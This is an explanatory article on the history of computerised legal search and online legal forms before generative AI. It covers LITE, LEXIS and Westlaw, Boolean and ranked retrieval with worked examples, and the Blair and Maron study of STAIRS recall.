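# Computerised legal search and online legal forms before generative AI, and whether they were artificial intelligence

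## Legal research and drafting before computers, and the first computer systems

Computerised legal search means using a computer to find statutes, court decisions and other legal texts in a stored collection. Online legal forms are programs, most of them now websites, that ask a user questions and put the answers into a legal document such as a will or a lease. American lawyers ran the first computer searches around 1960, and programs that drafted documents from a user's answers followed in the 1970s. Both came decades before generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, which compose new text on request.

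Legal search is a branch of information retrieval, the field that studies how to find the documents in a stored collection that meet a person's need. Artificial intelligence has many competing definitions, but in the plainest sense it is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them.

### Finding the law in print

In the United States, as in other countries whose law descends from England's, a court's decision can bind later courts. Lawyers call such a decision a precedent, and much of the law exists only in precedents. *Sources of American Law*, a textbook for law students (Steenken and Brooks, 2023), gives the example of the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees "due process" to people accused of crimes but says little about what that means. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court read those words as requiring the police to tell suspects in custody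 about their rights before questioning them. In later decisions, courts worked out what counts as custody and questioning. A lawyer could not learn these rules from the Constitution alone, and risked losing a case by missing a decision that the opponent had found.

Lawyers looked for decisions in printed volumes called reporters. The West Publishing Company of St Paul, Minnesota, began to collect appeal court decisions systematically in the late nineteenth century, and it still dominates the printed trade. A citation such as "721 F. Supp. 906" refers to page 906 of volume 721 of the *Federal Supplement*. Because reporters are arranged by date, a lawyer who has a legal problem but no citation cannot use that arrangement to find relevant decisions.

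West's editors wrote headnotes, short summaries that each state one point of law in a decision, and gave every headnote a topic and a "key number" standing for a legal issue. West reprinted the headnotes in separate volumes called digests, sorted by key number. A lawyer with a question about, say, police custody looked through the topic's outline for the right number, read the headnotes under it, copied down the citations and looked up the decisions in the reporters.

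Lawyers then had to check whether a later court had overruled the decision. They could use a citator, which lists the later cases that cite a given case. The best known in America was *Shepard's Citations*. Citators also let a lawyer work forward from an old decision to newer ones on the same point, because judges normally cite the earlier judgments that bear on a case. *Legal Information Retrieval by Computer* (Tapper, 1974) used these citations to test computer searches. Colin Tapper taught law at Oxford and was one of the first people in Britain to run such tests.

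Every research tool except the citator depended on an editor's choice of heading. In *Computerized Research in the Law*, a guide for the offices of state attorneys general, Stewart (1976) pointed out that a case under the wrong heading was lost, and that a printed index had room for only a few entries per case. Cases on whether a party gave enough in return for a promise, which lawyers call adequacy of consideration, could be listed under contracts, sales of property or settlements of injury claims, and two competent editors might disagree about which. Editors also seldom went back to old decisions whose importance had changed. The amount of law to be indexed was growing too. Stewart put American law at over 3 million decisions and 1.8 million statutes, with about 30,000 new cases and 15,000 new statutes a year, compared with 5,000 reported decisions in the time of Edward Coke, the English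 judge of the early seventeenth century.

### Drafting from form books

Lawyers usually copied routine documents from a form book, a printed collection of model wills, deeds, contracts and court papers, with blanks for names, dates and sums and alternative clauses for common situations. Editors often added notes on when to use each clause. The lawyer picked a model, struck out what did not apply and filled in the blanks, and a secretary typed the result. Many offices also copied from their own past documents, which risked leaving an earlier client's name in a later client's will.

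Choosing the clauses took legal judgement, and most of the remaining work was typing. Large offices also had trouble keeping track of the work they had already done. At the US Department of Justice, which had 94 US attorneys' offices, a lawyer might spend weeks on a question that a colleague had researched some months before. Stewart writes that, to address this, the department required typists in the 1970s to prepare briefs on magnetic typewriters, so that the text could go straight into a searchable computer file.

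### Kelso's proposal and Horty's searches

The idea of searching the law by machine is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1946 Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, asked in a *Rocky Mountain Law Review* article whether the law needed a technological revolution. *The History of Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, a post on the Canadian legal website Slaw, quotes his answer at length. Kelso complained of lawyers "plodding from library to library" and copying out notes by hand, and he wanted a machine to free them for the social and economic side of the law. He also expected that courts would stop issuing conflicting decisions by accident and that lawyers would stop giving wrong advice, but no search tool has yet achieved this.

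Nobody could have built his system at the time. ENIAC, the first electronic computer, was finished only in 1945, and the US Army had ordered it to calculate the paths of shells. The Norwegian law professor Bing (2010) writes in *Let There Be LITE*, the fullest short history of the subject, that using such machines on ordinary prose would have seemed "exotic indeed".

John Horty, a lawyer who directed the Health Law Center at the University of Pittsburgh, ran the first computer searches that worked. He began in 1959 with Pennsylvania's health statutes, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Law; his staff punched the text onto cards and then copied it to magnetic tape. Horty wanted to compile a manual of health law, but Tapper explains that the existing indexes missed many of the sections he needed. Loading an index into the computer would have reproduced the gaps, so he loaded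 the full text of the statutes and had the computer list where each word occurred, leaving out a few very common ones. This method, called full-text search, searches the words of the documents themselves, without relying on labels assigned by an editor.

A second job made the project well known. The Pennsylvania legislature wanted to replace "retarded child" with "exceptional child" throughout its laws, and its rules required an amending act to identify every passage it changed. The project probably began earlier, with the health-law compilation. Tapper and Stewart both start there, and Stewart treats the phrase search as a later use of files that already existed. Bing, writing some thirty-five years after them, says Horty went to the university's computing centre only after hiring two successive groups of students to read through the statutes and finding their work poor, which would make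 the phrase search the origin of the project.

Stewart puts the Pennsylvania statutes at 31,113 sections and about 6.2 million words, but one of Horty's two computers, an IBM 650, could hold only 2,000 ten-digit numbers in its main memory. The text therefore stayed on tape, which the machine had to read from end to end. To save running time, Horty's staff collected several searches and ran them together, and the lawyer got a printout some time later.

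Horty demonstrated the system to the American Bar Association in 1960. By the following summer the association had an Electronic Data Retrieval Committee. *Jurimetrics* (Loevinger, 1961), an address written for that committee, discussed the use of science and prediction in law. Loevinger was then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

The first standing service grew directly out of the Pittsburgh work. Air Force lawyers in Denver began studying the idea in 1961. In October 1963 they contracted with the university to load the United States Code, which collects the federal statutes, and some decisions of the Comptroller General, who rules on federal spending. They launched the service on 13 November 1963 as LITE, for Legal Information Thru Electronics. Much of the loading presumably came after the launch, since the contract was only weeks old. LITE ran searches for federal agencies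 and later for state and local government, typically at $50 a search by 1976, but never for private lawyers.

Horty left the university in 1968 to found Aspen Systems, a company that planned to store the statutes of all fifty states and sell searches of them. Customers complained that results came slowly, that too many were irrelevant, and that they could not tell whether the text was up to date. Aspen gave up the fifty-state plan. By 1976 part of its income came from keeping the statutes of about sixteen states in computer files, a service more for legislatures than for lawyers.

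### OBAR, LEXIS and Westlaw

Statutes are short, and practising lawyers seldom need them alone. A system for searching case law would be more useful, and lawyers in Ohio set out to get one. In 1964 the Ohio State Bar Association began a three-year inquiry into computerised research. It found no existing system good enough, and in January 1967 it set up a non-profit company, Ohio Bar Automated Research (OBAR), to develop one. *The Computer in the Law Firm*, a paper in business history, describes how these lawyers at first wanted to save the hours spent taking books off shelves, and later wanted to remove the intermediaries between lawyers and the cases.

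OBAR hired Data Corporation, a Dayton firm that had written a full-text search system in 1964 for Air Force reconnaissance documents. The Mead Corporation, a paper manufacturer, bought Data Corporation in 1968 according to most accounts, or in the summer of 1969 according to Stewart. Mead wanted the firm's ink-jet printing technology and acquired the legal project with it. Consultants advised Mead to build a business on legal search. In February 1970 it created a subsidiary, Mead Data Central, with one of the consultants, the lawyer Jerome Rubin, as vice president.

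Accounts differ on where the ideas behind computerised legal search came from. Ebersole (1977), in *Emergence of Computer-Assisted Research as an Established Legal Tool*, credits research in library science during the 1950s and early 1960s. Bing holds that lawyers developed text retrieval for themselves, because they need the exact words of a law, whereas a chemist can work from a summary. Horty's case supports Bing's account, since Tapper notes that Horty did not know of the methods that researchers at Cranfield in England had devised for measuring search performance. The Ohio system started as military software, so it does not fit either account neatly.

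By 1972 lawyers in Ohio and New York could search at a terminal and see results within minutes. Ward (1972), in *The Computers Are Coming!*, described the terminal to fellow Colorado lawyers as a "TV console" with a typewriter keyboard. In March of that year, at a conference in Atlanta, Rubin announced that the search system would go on general sale under the name LEXIS. It opened in April 1973 with case law from Ohio and New York and a library of federal tax material. Overseas contractors, whose operators did not know English, had typed each old decision twice to catch errors.

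Tapper reported in 1974 that lawyers were slow to adopt Mead's service, even in Ohio. By the end of the decade, Mead announced that every American law firm with more than 100 partners subscribed. That was the company's own count, but firms of that size could afford the fees. The two standard plans in 1976 required at least $1,000 or $2,500 of use a month.

Rubin's announcement alarmed West because LEXIS threatened to replace its printed reporters and digests. Voedisch, one of West's programmers, estimates in his memoir *WESTLAW ... an early history* (2015) that the company was then at least six years behind. West decided that writing its own software would take too long, and in 1973 it licensed a search program called QUIC/LAW from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. When a colleague objected that an online service would only hasten the death of the books, West's president, Dwight Opperman,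 replied that in that case "we have to be the ones who kill them". Voedisch was writing largely from memory some forty years later, so the wording may be approximate. The books survived, and he recalls that West shipped more of them in 1996 than ever before.

Westlaw went live in April 1975. Its first customer, the law school of Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, paid $1,200 a month plus $2.50 a search. The system held only West's headnotes until January 1978, when West added the full decisions.

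### Britain, Canada and continental Europe

QUIC/LAW began in 1968 as an offshoot of Professor Hugh Lawford's collection of British Commonwealth treaties and became a Canadian legal service in its own right. In Britain, the physicist and barrister Bryan Niblett, who had come across Horty's work during a year in California, wrote a search program called STATUS at the Atomic Energy Authority. He intended its database to hold all the statutes. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, advised that this would infringe the government printer's monopoly, so Niblett limited the database to atomic energy regulations.

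In continental Europe, courts and ministries did much of what companies did in America. Bing attributes this to the welfare state, because as social benefits became legal rights, people appealed against refusals, and officials needed to find unpublished earlier rulings. West Germany's JURIS therefore started with social and tax law. Europe's first working system, Belgium's CREDOC of 1967, came from the legal profession. It searched index terms assigned by people, and Italy's highest court similarly searched abstracts of its own decisions. Searching full text took a lot of computing power, which Europeans had less of, and legal trainees who could do the indexing were easier to find.

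Free access to legal materials came with the internet. Cornell Law School opened its Legal Information Institute in 1992, offering federal statutes and recent Supreme Court opinions to anyone. Two Australian universities followed with AustLII in 1995.

### Forms on computers

Computers were first used in legal drafting as text editors. Stewart found that by 1976 more than thirty states had begun using bill-drafting systems, which spared typists from retyping a whole bill after each amendment. These systems did not ask the user questions or choose clauses. Prototypes of programs that did both appeared in the 1970s, including one that James Sprowl developed at the American Bar Foundation, a research institute in Chicago. By the mid-1980s, consumers could buy software for writing a will on a home computer, and in 2001 LegalZoom opened a website where they could answer questions and order the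 finished document.

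## How computerised legal search works

Horty's computer read the whole tape for every batch of searches. This was practical for one state's statutes, but by the mid-1970s LEXIS held about 4.5 billion characters. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* (1976), an American Bar Foundation study that deals mainly with LEXIS, notes that a computer could still read every document for every search, but that this is too expensive once people search often. Mead's program therefore read the text once, in advance, to build an index of the words.

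### Building the word index

Entering the text into the computer was itself a large expense. Typing cost between 50 cents and $2.50 per thousand characters, according to the study. At 75 cents, the Ohio library's 535 million characters would cost about $400,000 to type. Mead stored the text on magnetic disks because a disk drive, unlike a tape drive, can move its reading head straight to one document.

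The indexing program numbers the words of each document in order. For every different word, it lists each place the word occurs, giving the document and the position within it. Computer scientists call the result an inverted file, because it lists the documents under each word instead of the words under each document. In theory, one could rebuild the documents from the index, except for very common words, which the program, like Horty's, skips to save space and time.

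To answer a query, the program looks up the list for each search word and combines the lists. AND keeps the documents on both lists, OR keeps those on either, and AND NOT removes those on the second list from the first. The name "Boolean" comes from Boolean algebra, the mathematics of combining classes in this way. Limits on the distance between words are an addition to Boolean algebra, and the program checks them using the position numbers. It does not have to open a document until the lawyer asks to read it.

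### Five invented cases

Suppose a lawyer searches a collection of five very short cases for decisions on when people must pay for harm done by their dogs.

| Case | Text | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner of the dog must pay the injured postman. | Yes |
| 2 | A dog that had already bitten two children escaped and bit a third, so its owner is liable. | Yes |
| 3 | Police found a stolen dog. The owner of the van was acquitted. | No |
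| 4 | The owner of a hound is liable for its bite. | Yes |
| 5 | A farmer must pay because his terrier injured a child. | Yes |

If the program counts every word, it lists "dog" as word 5 of case 1, word 2 of case 2 and word 5 of case 3. It lists "owner" as word 2 of case 1, word 16 of case 2, word 7 of case 3 and word 2 of case 4. "Hound" occurs only in case 4 and "terrier" only in case 5.

| Query | Cases returned | Relevant cases missed |
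|---|---|---|
| dog AND owner | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| (dog OR hound) AND owner | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| dog within five words of owner | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
| dog in the same sentence as owner | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| (dog OR hound) in the same sentence as owner | 1, 2, 4 | 5 |

For the "within five words" query, the program subtracts one position from the other. The difference is 3 in case 1, 14 in case 2 and 2 in case 3, so the program drops case 2, which is relevant, and wrongly keeps the case about the van. The "same sentence" query avoids both mistakes, but it works only if the index also records where sentences end. No query in the table finds case 5, which contains neither "dog" nor "owner". To find it, the lawyer would have to think of "terrier" and "farmer", or other words in the text.

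Real systems differed from this example in small ways. LEXIS numbered only the words it indexed, which did not include "of". In "doctrine of res ipsa loquitur" (a rule for inferring negligence from the accident itself), "doctrine" and "loquitur" were therefore three positions apart. Users could also shorten a word to match all its endings. On Westlaw, "injur!" matched "injury", "injuries" and "injured".

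A search usually took several attempts. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* gives an example from the New York cases on LEXIS, in which a lawyer wanted decisions about collisions between cars and bicycles. A search for "automobile OR car AND accident", in which LEXIS applied OR before AND, returned 4,352 decisions. Adding "AND bicyclist" cut that to four, too few to be of much use, and widening the last term with "OR bicycle OR tricycle" raised it to 60. The lawyer could see the number of results after each change, but not how many relevant decisions the search had excluded.

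Vendors argued over whether to limit a search by word distance or by grammar. LEXIS used word distance, and QUIC/LAW, the Canadian program that West had licensed, used sentences and paragraphs. According to Voedisch, QUIC/LAW's developers told West that ignoring sentence boundaries ruined precision, meaning the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Case 3 is an example. But if a judge writes "The dog bit the postman. Its owner is liable", the sentence limit misses a relevant case that the five-word limit finds. When West rebuilt its index for full text, it stored word positions as well as sentence and paragraph breaks, partly so that lawyers trained on LEXIS could later type their usual commands into Westlaw, which became possible in 1984.

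### Headnotes or full text

An index can contain only the words in its collection, and in the 1970s the two American companies disagreed about whose words to include. Mead loaded the judges' own words. In 1974 its president, Jerome Rubin, and a co-author presented this as the chief merit of LEXIS, because it removed "third-party judgment between the researcher and the legal authority". The 1972 conference in Atlanta where Rubin announced LEXIS had also concluded that legal search systems should cover the full text.

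West began with its headnotes partly because it already had them in computer files for typesetting its digests. Voedisch says there was also an editorial reason, which was that hundreds of judges and their clerks describe the same point of law in different words, while West's editors had developed a fairly uniform vocabulary. A lawyer who knew that vocabulary could find cases that a search of the judges' wording would miss. In the example above, an editor would probably have summarised case 5 as something like "owner liable for injury by dog", and the first query would then have found it. The lawyer could also take the key number from one good headnote and search for that, which found more headnotes that contained none of the original search words.

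West's lead editor said that, using headnotes alone, he would always find more relevant cases and fewer irrelevant ones than an experienced LEXIS user. Voedisch does not report any test of this claim. He thinks the editor may have been right, but that it made no difference because lawyers in Ohio and New York were already used to searching full text.

The editor's argument has weaknesses too. Editors are less uniform than he assumed. *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (Salton, 1986) quotes an estimate by Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the Cranfield tests of search performance, that two experienced indexers using the same list of approved terms may agree on only 30 per cent of the terms for a document. The figure for headnotes may well have been higher, because Cleverdon worked mainly with scientific papers and West trained its editors in one house style. A headnote also states a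 rule and leaves out most of the facts, so a lawyer looking for accidents with a particular machine needs the full decision, where the machine's name is likely to appear.

Whether a full-text search finds a decision depends on the words the judge used, so *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* describes judges as the unwitting indexers of these systems. It repeats a warning from the newsletter of LITE, the Air Force service, about a user who searched for "black light" or "mineral light" in a court martial case and found nothing. The facts concerned fluorescent powder under ultraviolet light, and a search on those words would have found seven relevant cases. Sprowl (1981) observed in *WESTLAW vs LEXIS* that lawyers who knew an area of law searched it faster because they knew the judges' vocabulary.

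In November 1976 West's president ordered that the system search the full text of decisions by January 1978. The programmers had to rebuild the whole system because the old software checked whether two words were in the same sentence by scanning the text. That was tolerable for a one-paragraph headnote but far too slow for whole decisions. The new index recorded the position of every word, so the software could make the check without reading the text.

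West kept the headnotes. Each case on the new system contained the judge's decision together with West's synopsis, headnotes and topic lines, a combination the company later sold as "Full Text PLUS". West claimed that these editorial additions raised the number of cases retrieved by a search by 15 per cent. Voedisch repeats the figure without describing the searches behind it. Some increase was certain, because adding words to a document can only create new matches, unless the query uses NOT. But some of the extra cases may have been irrelevant, so the figure does not measure recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Still, the additions probably helped searches find at least some relevant cases that LEXIS missed, in the way West's editor had described.

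Others had reached the same compromise. The Justice Department's search system, JURIS, already attached West's key numbers to its documents, and its staff could add an indexing term after an important search had missed a case. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* proposed something similar for LEXIS, with a number sign before each added term so that users could tell an indexer's words from a judge's.

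### Ranking by word weights

A Boolean query divides the collection into documents that match and documents that do not. Turtle, Morton and Larntz describe the drawbacks in *System of document representation retrieval by successive iterated probability sampling*, a West patent from the 1990s. The search returns every match, however many there are. If the lawyer narrows the query to get a manageable number, the search misses relevant cases, and a case that satisfies all but one of the conditions does not appear. The order of the results was little help either, because early Boolean systems sorted them by date (Locke and Zuccon, 2022, *Case law retrieval*).

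Ranked search gives each document a score and lists the highest first. Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell University, explains the usual basis for the score with the word "pear". A document that uses it many times is probably about pears. If every other document in the collection uses it too, however, the word is useless for telling them apart. A word should therefore count for more if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection:

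weight of a word in a document = *tf* × *idf*

Here *tf* (term frequency) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *idf* (inverse document frequency) gets smaller as more documents contain the word. In its simplest form, *idf* is 1 divided by the number of documents that contain the word.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 decisions, of which 20 contain "dog" and 200 contain "owner". Decision A uses "dog" six times and "owner" twice. Decision B uses "dog" once and "owner" twelve times.

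- Decision A scores 6 × 1/20 + 2 × 1/200 = 0.31.
- Decision B scores 1 × 1/20 + 12 × 1/200 = 0.11.

A comes first, although B contains more of the search words (13 against 8).

In this version one "dog" counts as much as ten "owners", which is rather extreme. Salton also gives a weight from probability theory, log((*N* − *n*)/*n*) plus a constant, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Without the constant, "dog" gets log 49 and "owner" gets log 4, so "dog" counts for about 2.8 times as much. A still scores higher, but by less. In another model that Salton describes, the most useful words are of middling frequency, occurring in up to about a tenth of the documents. Very rare words are less useful because they do little to separate the documents that don't contain them.

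Lawyers could use statistical search long before the 1990s. The American Bar Foundation and IBM experimented with it on court decisions in the 1960s. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* lists QUIC/LAW and the first Westlaw as hybrids that let users choose between Boolean and statistical search. LEXIS, the market leader, used Boolean search.

### Asking in plain English

In 1992 West offered ranked search under the name WIN, short for "Westlaw Is Natural". Users typed a question in ordinary English, with no operators. Tenopir (1993), in *Natural Language Searching with WIN*, counted Westlaw among the first major commercial online systems to accept such questions and return documents that matched only part of them. Mead soon followed with FREESTYLE for LEXIS, which also took plain English and ranked the results statistically.

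WIN came partly out of university research. CIIR, the information retrieval centre at the University of Massachusetts, records a 1992 contract covering West's use of the centre's InQuery system in WIN. Howard Turtle, who had worked on the underlying model with the Massachusetts researcher Bruce Croft, joined West. The fullest account of the design is a patent that West applied for in 1991, *Method and apparatus for information retrieval from a database*, in which Turtle follows one question through the system. The commercial product may have differed in its details.

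The question asks about the liability of the United States, under the Federal Tort Claims Act, for injuries to employees of an independent contractor working for a government agency. For the equivalent Boolean query, a lawyer had to think of "employee", "worker", "crewman" and "crewmember", put "tort" within two words of "claim", and require the main ideas to occur in one paragraph. With a plain question, the program does most of the preparation:

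1. It removes words such as "what", "is" and "under", which say nothing about the subject.
2. It cuts the remaining words to their stems, so that "liability" becomes "liabil".
3. It compares runs of stems with a stored list of phrases from law dictionaries and names of statutes. "Federal Tort Claims Act" thereby becomes a single search term instead of four common words.
4. It can compare the question with West's topic definitions and add up to four key numbers. For this question they include one for personal injury claims against the United States and one for workers' compensation.

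If the question contains a citation, the program turns the citation into a distance query. For example, "46 U.S.C. 688" becomes a search for 46 within five words of 688. The program can also suggest broader, narrower or related terms, which the user may add.

The program then works out, for each document and each search term, the probability that the term correctly describes the document:

*P* = 0.4 + 0.6 × *idf* × *tf*

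Both factors in this formula range from 0 to 1. West's *tf* also depends on how often the document's most frequent word occurs, so that long decisions don't rank highest just because they are long. If both factors are 0.5, the result is 0.55. A document that lacks the term still gets 0.4, because a text can be about something without naming it. One missing word therefore no longer rules a case out. If a decision contains only part of the Act's full name, such as "tort claims", the program usually gives partial credit.

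The document's final score is the average over all the terms. Turtle's example has eleven terms, with probabilities between 0.400 and 0.543. They add up to 5.033, so the average is 0.458. The scores are good for ranking documents, but despite being called a probability, 0.458 does not mean there is a 46 per cent chance that the lawyer will find the case useful. A document containing none of the search terms would still score 0.4, although it would probably be irrelevant.

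The formula is based on a Bayesian inference network, a diagram of linked statements in which the probability of each depends on those that lead to it. The links run from a document to the words and phrases in it, then to the ideas in the question, and finally to what the user needs to know. According to a textbook on the website of Stanford NLP, a research group, the model consists of a large network for the documents, which the program can compute in advance, and another for the query. West's version treats every search term as independent evidence, so the calculation reduces to the average just described.

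All this uses the same kind of word index as a Boolean search. The number of documents on a word's list gives its frequency in the collection, and the number of positions under one document gives its frequency there. Phrases are harder, because the index lists single words and nobody can foresee every phrase users will type. Counting a phrase across half a million documents took too much computing, so Turtle and colleagues devised a way to estimate from a sample how many documents contain it. After every 25 documents containing the phrase, the program calculates a likely maximum and minimum for the whole collection. It stops once the two would give *idf* values within 0.05 of each other, and uses the midpoint. It also abandons documents that can no longer reach the top of the ranking. The patent's example is a search that picks the 20 most probable documents out of 500,000.

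### Who makes the choices

The designs differ mainly in who has to think of the right words, and who settles which cases the lawyer sees first.

| Design | The user's choices | The editor's choices | The program's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headnote search (Westlaw, 1975) | Search words or a key number | Which points of law to summarise, in what words, under which key number | Matches the query against the headnotes |
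| Boolean full-text search (LEXIS, 1973) | All search words and synonyms, how to join them, how far apart they may stand, when to stop revising | Almost none; the judge's wording does the work of an index | Returns every exact match |
| Boolean search of full text with headnotes (Westlaw, 1978) | The same as on LEXIS | Extra wording and key numbers for each case | Returns every exact match, in the decision or the headnotes |
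| Ranked search (Westlaw, 1992) | The question, and any suggested terms to add | Headnotes and key numbers, which now also affect the score | Picks out the terms and phrases, weights them, orders the cases and cuts off the list |

A lawyer can explain a Boolean result by pointing to the words in the case, and if the search goes wrong, can usually see which condition to change. It is much harder to explain why a ranked search put one case third and another thirtieth, even though ranked search did better in Turtle's own tests. Later systems made the order harder still to explain by scoring more than words. Locke and Zuccon mention the court, the user's jurisdiction, citations and records of earlier searches. According to UNC Law Library's *From Westlaw to Westlaw Advantage* (2025), WestlawNext, released in 2010, was the first version of Westlaw to rank cases partly by other customers' behaviour.

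## How much of the relevant material the searches found

The search for "dog AND owner" returned cases 1, 2 and 3 of the five invented dog cases. Two of these three were relevant, so its precision was 2/3, or 67 per cent. The search found two of the four relevant cases in the collection, so its recall was 2/4, or 50 per cent.

A lawyer can raise recall by widening the search, but this usually lowers precision. A search that returns the whole collection, for example, has 100 per cent recall but saves the lawyer no reading.

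Precision is easy to measure because the lawyer reads the results anyway. To measure recall, someone has to find out how many relevant documents the search missed. With five cases this takes a minute, but with tens of thousands of documents it can take months.

### A test on 40,000 lawsuit documents

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known attempt to measure this. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. It tested STAIRS, an IBM program for Boolean full-text search, on documents that a company had loaded into the program to defend a lawsuit. A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case, but Bauman (1994), in *Text retrieval*, identified the company as Bechtel, a contractor for the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) around San Francisco.

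Blair worked for Bechtel at the time as a document retrieval specialist. Bechtel had other lawsuits pending and wanted opponents to believe that it had its documents under control. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) reports that IBM said its own studies had shown recall of 80 to 90 per cent. Everyone involved would have welcomed a good result, so the poor result is easier to believe.

The collection had just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages on paper. Editors had usually entered only the most significant parts of each document into STAIRS, a little over 100,000 pages in total (Blair 1986, *Full Text Retrieval*). This may have lowered recall somewhat, because a search could not match words that the editors had left out.

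Bechtel's two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew the case and had used STAIRS before, turned each request into Boolean queries and sent copies of the documents they found to the lawyer who wrote it. The lawyer marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. Some queries went through ten or more revisions. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents on each request, and all of the vital ones. Blair and Maron began measuring only after the lawyer had confirmed in writing that the results were good enough. They scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

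The researchers then had to estimate how many relevant documents the paralegals had missed. A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, and random samples from all 40,000 documents turned up no missed ones. So the researchers sampled where missed documents were more likely to be. If a paralegal had searched for A AND B AND C AND D, they sampled documents that met some of these conditions but not all, such as A AND B AND C AND NOT D. Four search terms give 14 such groups, which do not overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also added synonyms to the terms. They sent random samples from the groups to the lawyer who had made the request, without saying that the search had not retrieved them. They then used the share the lawyer marked as relevant to estimate the share in the whole group.

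| | Average of 40 requests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79.0% | 19.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 20.0% | 2.8% | 78.7% |

The lawyers believed that recall had exceeded 75 per cent on every request, but it did so on only one. On the request with the lowest recall, every document the paralegals found was relevant, but they missed about 97 per cent of the relevant material.

Recall was better for the documents marked vital, averaging 48.2 per cent, though the lawyers had asked for all of them. That average leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one in the collection, the average drops to 32.6 per cent.

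The recall figures are upper bounds because Blair and Maron counted missed documents only in the groups they sampled. Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents and they estimated from the samples that it missed another 120. Recall would be 30/150, or 20 per cent. If 50 more relevant documents lay outside the sampled groups, the true figure would be 30/200, or 15 per cent. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of the missed documents. The average recall also has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so "at most 20 per cent" is slightly too exact.

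To test whether the lawyers would have done better searching for themselves, the researchers picked five requests at random and had the lawyer repeat the search at the terminal. The lawyer's recall averaged 15.2 per cent and the paralegal's 10.7 per cent. The lawyer did better on three requests and worse on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five requests are too few to show that lawyers and paralegals search equally well, but even the lawyer's best score, 26.4 per cent, was far below the target.

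### Guessing the words of unseen documents

The paralegals' searches failed mainly because people described the same thing in different words. To find documents about the accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names involved. Angry writers called it an accident, but people who might be to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". Other documents discussed only the technical causes or were written before the accident.

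Technical terms were no more reliable. Other documents about "trap correction" called it "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". The inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and engineers who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they had run out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents. Many documents about the quantity of steel listed girders, beams and frames but never used that phrase. The searches also missed some documents because of misspellings such as "guage".

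A wider search was seldom practical, since some single words each matched more than 10,000 documents. The paralegals therefore added words with AND, and every added word excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with probabilities. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 70 per cent chance that a relevant document contains it, the search finds the document with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a second word, with chances of 50 and 60 per cent, the probability is 0.30. A search that requires both words finds the document with a probability of only 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.126. With five words, and a generous 70 per cent for each of the ten chances, the probability is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent.

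This calculation assumes that the words occur independently. The real loss is smaller because words on one subject tend to occur together, and because the paralegals combined the results of many queries. But the calculation still explains how competent people who knew the case could miss most of what they wanted. They had no reason to suspect this because they saw only the documents they had found, about four in five of which were relevant.

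### Salton's objections and the replies

Salton accepted Blair and Maron's numbers but not their suggestion that human indexing might be worth its cost after all. He pointed out that they had not tested any human indexing, and he compared the STAIRS result with tests of two other large systems. One was MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical articles, and the other searched aerospace reports collected by NASA.

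| Test | Documents | What the search used | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | 40,000 | Words of the text | 20% | 79% |
| MEDLARS, narrow searches | 700,000 | Indexers' terms | 19% | 80% |
| MEDLARS, average | 700,000 | Indexers' terms | 58% | 50% |
| MEDLARS, broad searches | 700,000 | Indexers' terms | 89% | 20% |
| NASA | 44,000 | Words of titles and abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| NASA | 44,000 | Indexers' terms | 56% | 74% |

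STAIRS did about as well as a narrow search of a professionally indexed collection. In the NASA test, searching the authors' own words found more than searching the indexers' terms. Salton concluded that the lawyers could have had higher recall by accepting lower precision, and that better software would have helped them, for example by weighting words by their frequency in the whole collection. Broad MEDLARS searches returned only 500 to 600 articles, so searching a large collection does not always produce an unmanageable number of results.

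MEDLARS, however, covered all of medicine, so almost any medical term excluded most of its documents, whereas every document in the STAIRS collection concerned the same railway. Salton himself thought that this variety of subject matter kept the MEDLARS results manageable, which rather weakens the comparison.

The recall figures in the table are not equally reliable either. Blair cites the information scientist Don Swanson, who had argued that the MEDLARS test and the Cranfield tests in England used biased ways of estimating recall. Swanson estimated that the second Cranfield project may have overlooked some 90 per cent of the relevant documents. Overlooking relevant documents makes the recall figure too high, so a careful test can produce a lower figure than a careless test of the same system.

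Blair and Maron's *Full-text information retrieval* (1990) replied to Salton point by point, and in 1996 Blair again discussed the problem of comparing recall figures. His example was a 1985 test by Carol Tenopir on articles from the *Harvard Business Review*, which supporters of full-text search liked to cite. Tenopir compared four ways of searching fewer than 1,000 articles and counted as relevant only what at least one of the four had found, so an article that all four missed did not lower any method's score. Full-text search did best, with an average of 3.5 relevant articles per search, compared with 1.2 for indexers' terms.

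Another possible defence of STAIRS is that the users were at fault, because the right query would have found everything. Blair and Maron had answered this in 1985 by comparing STAIRS to a combination lock sold without the combination.

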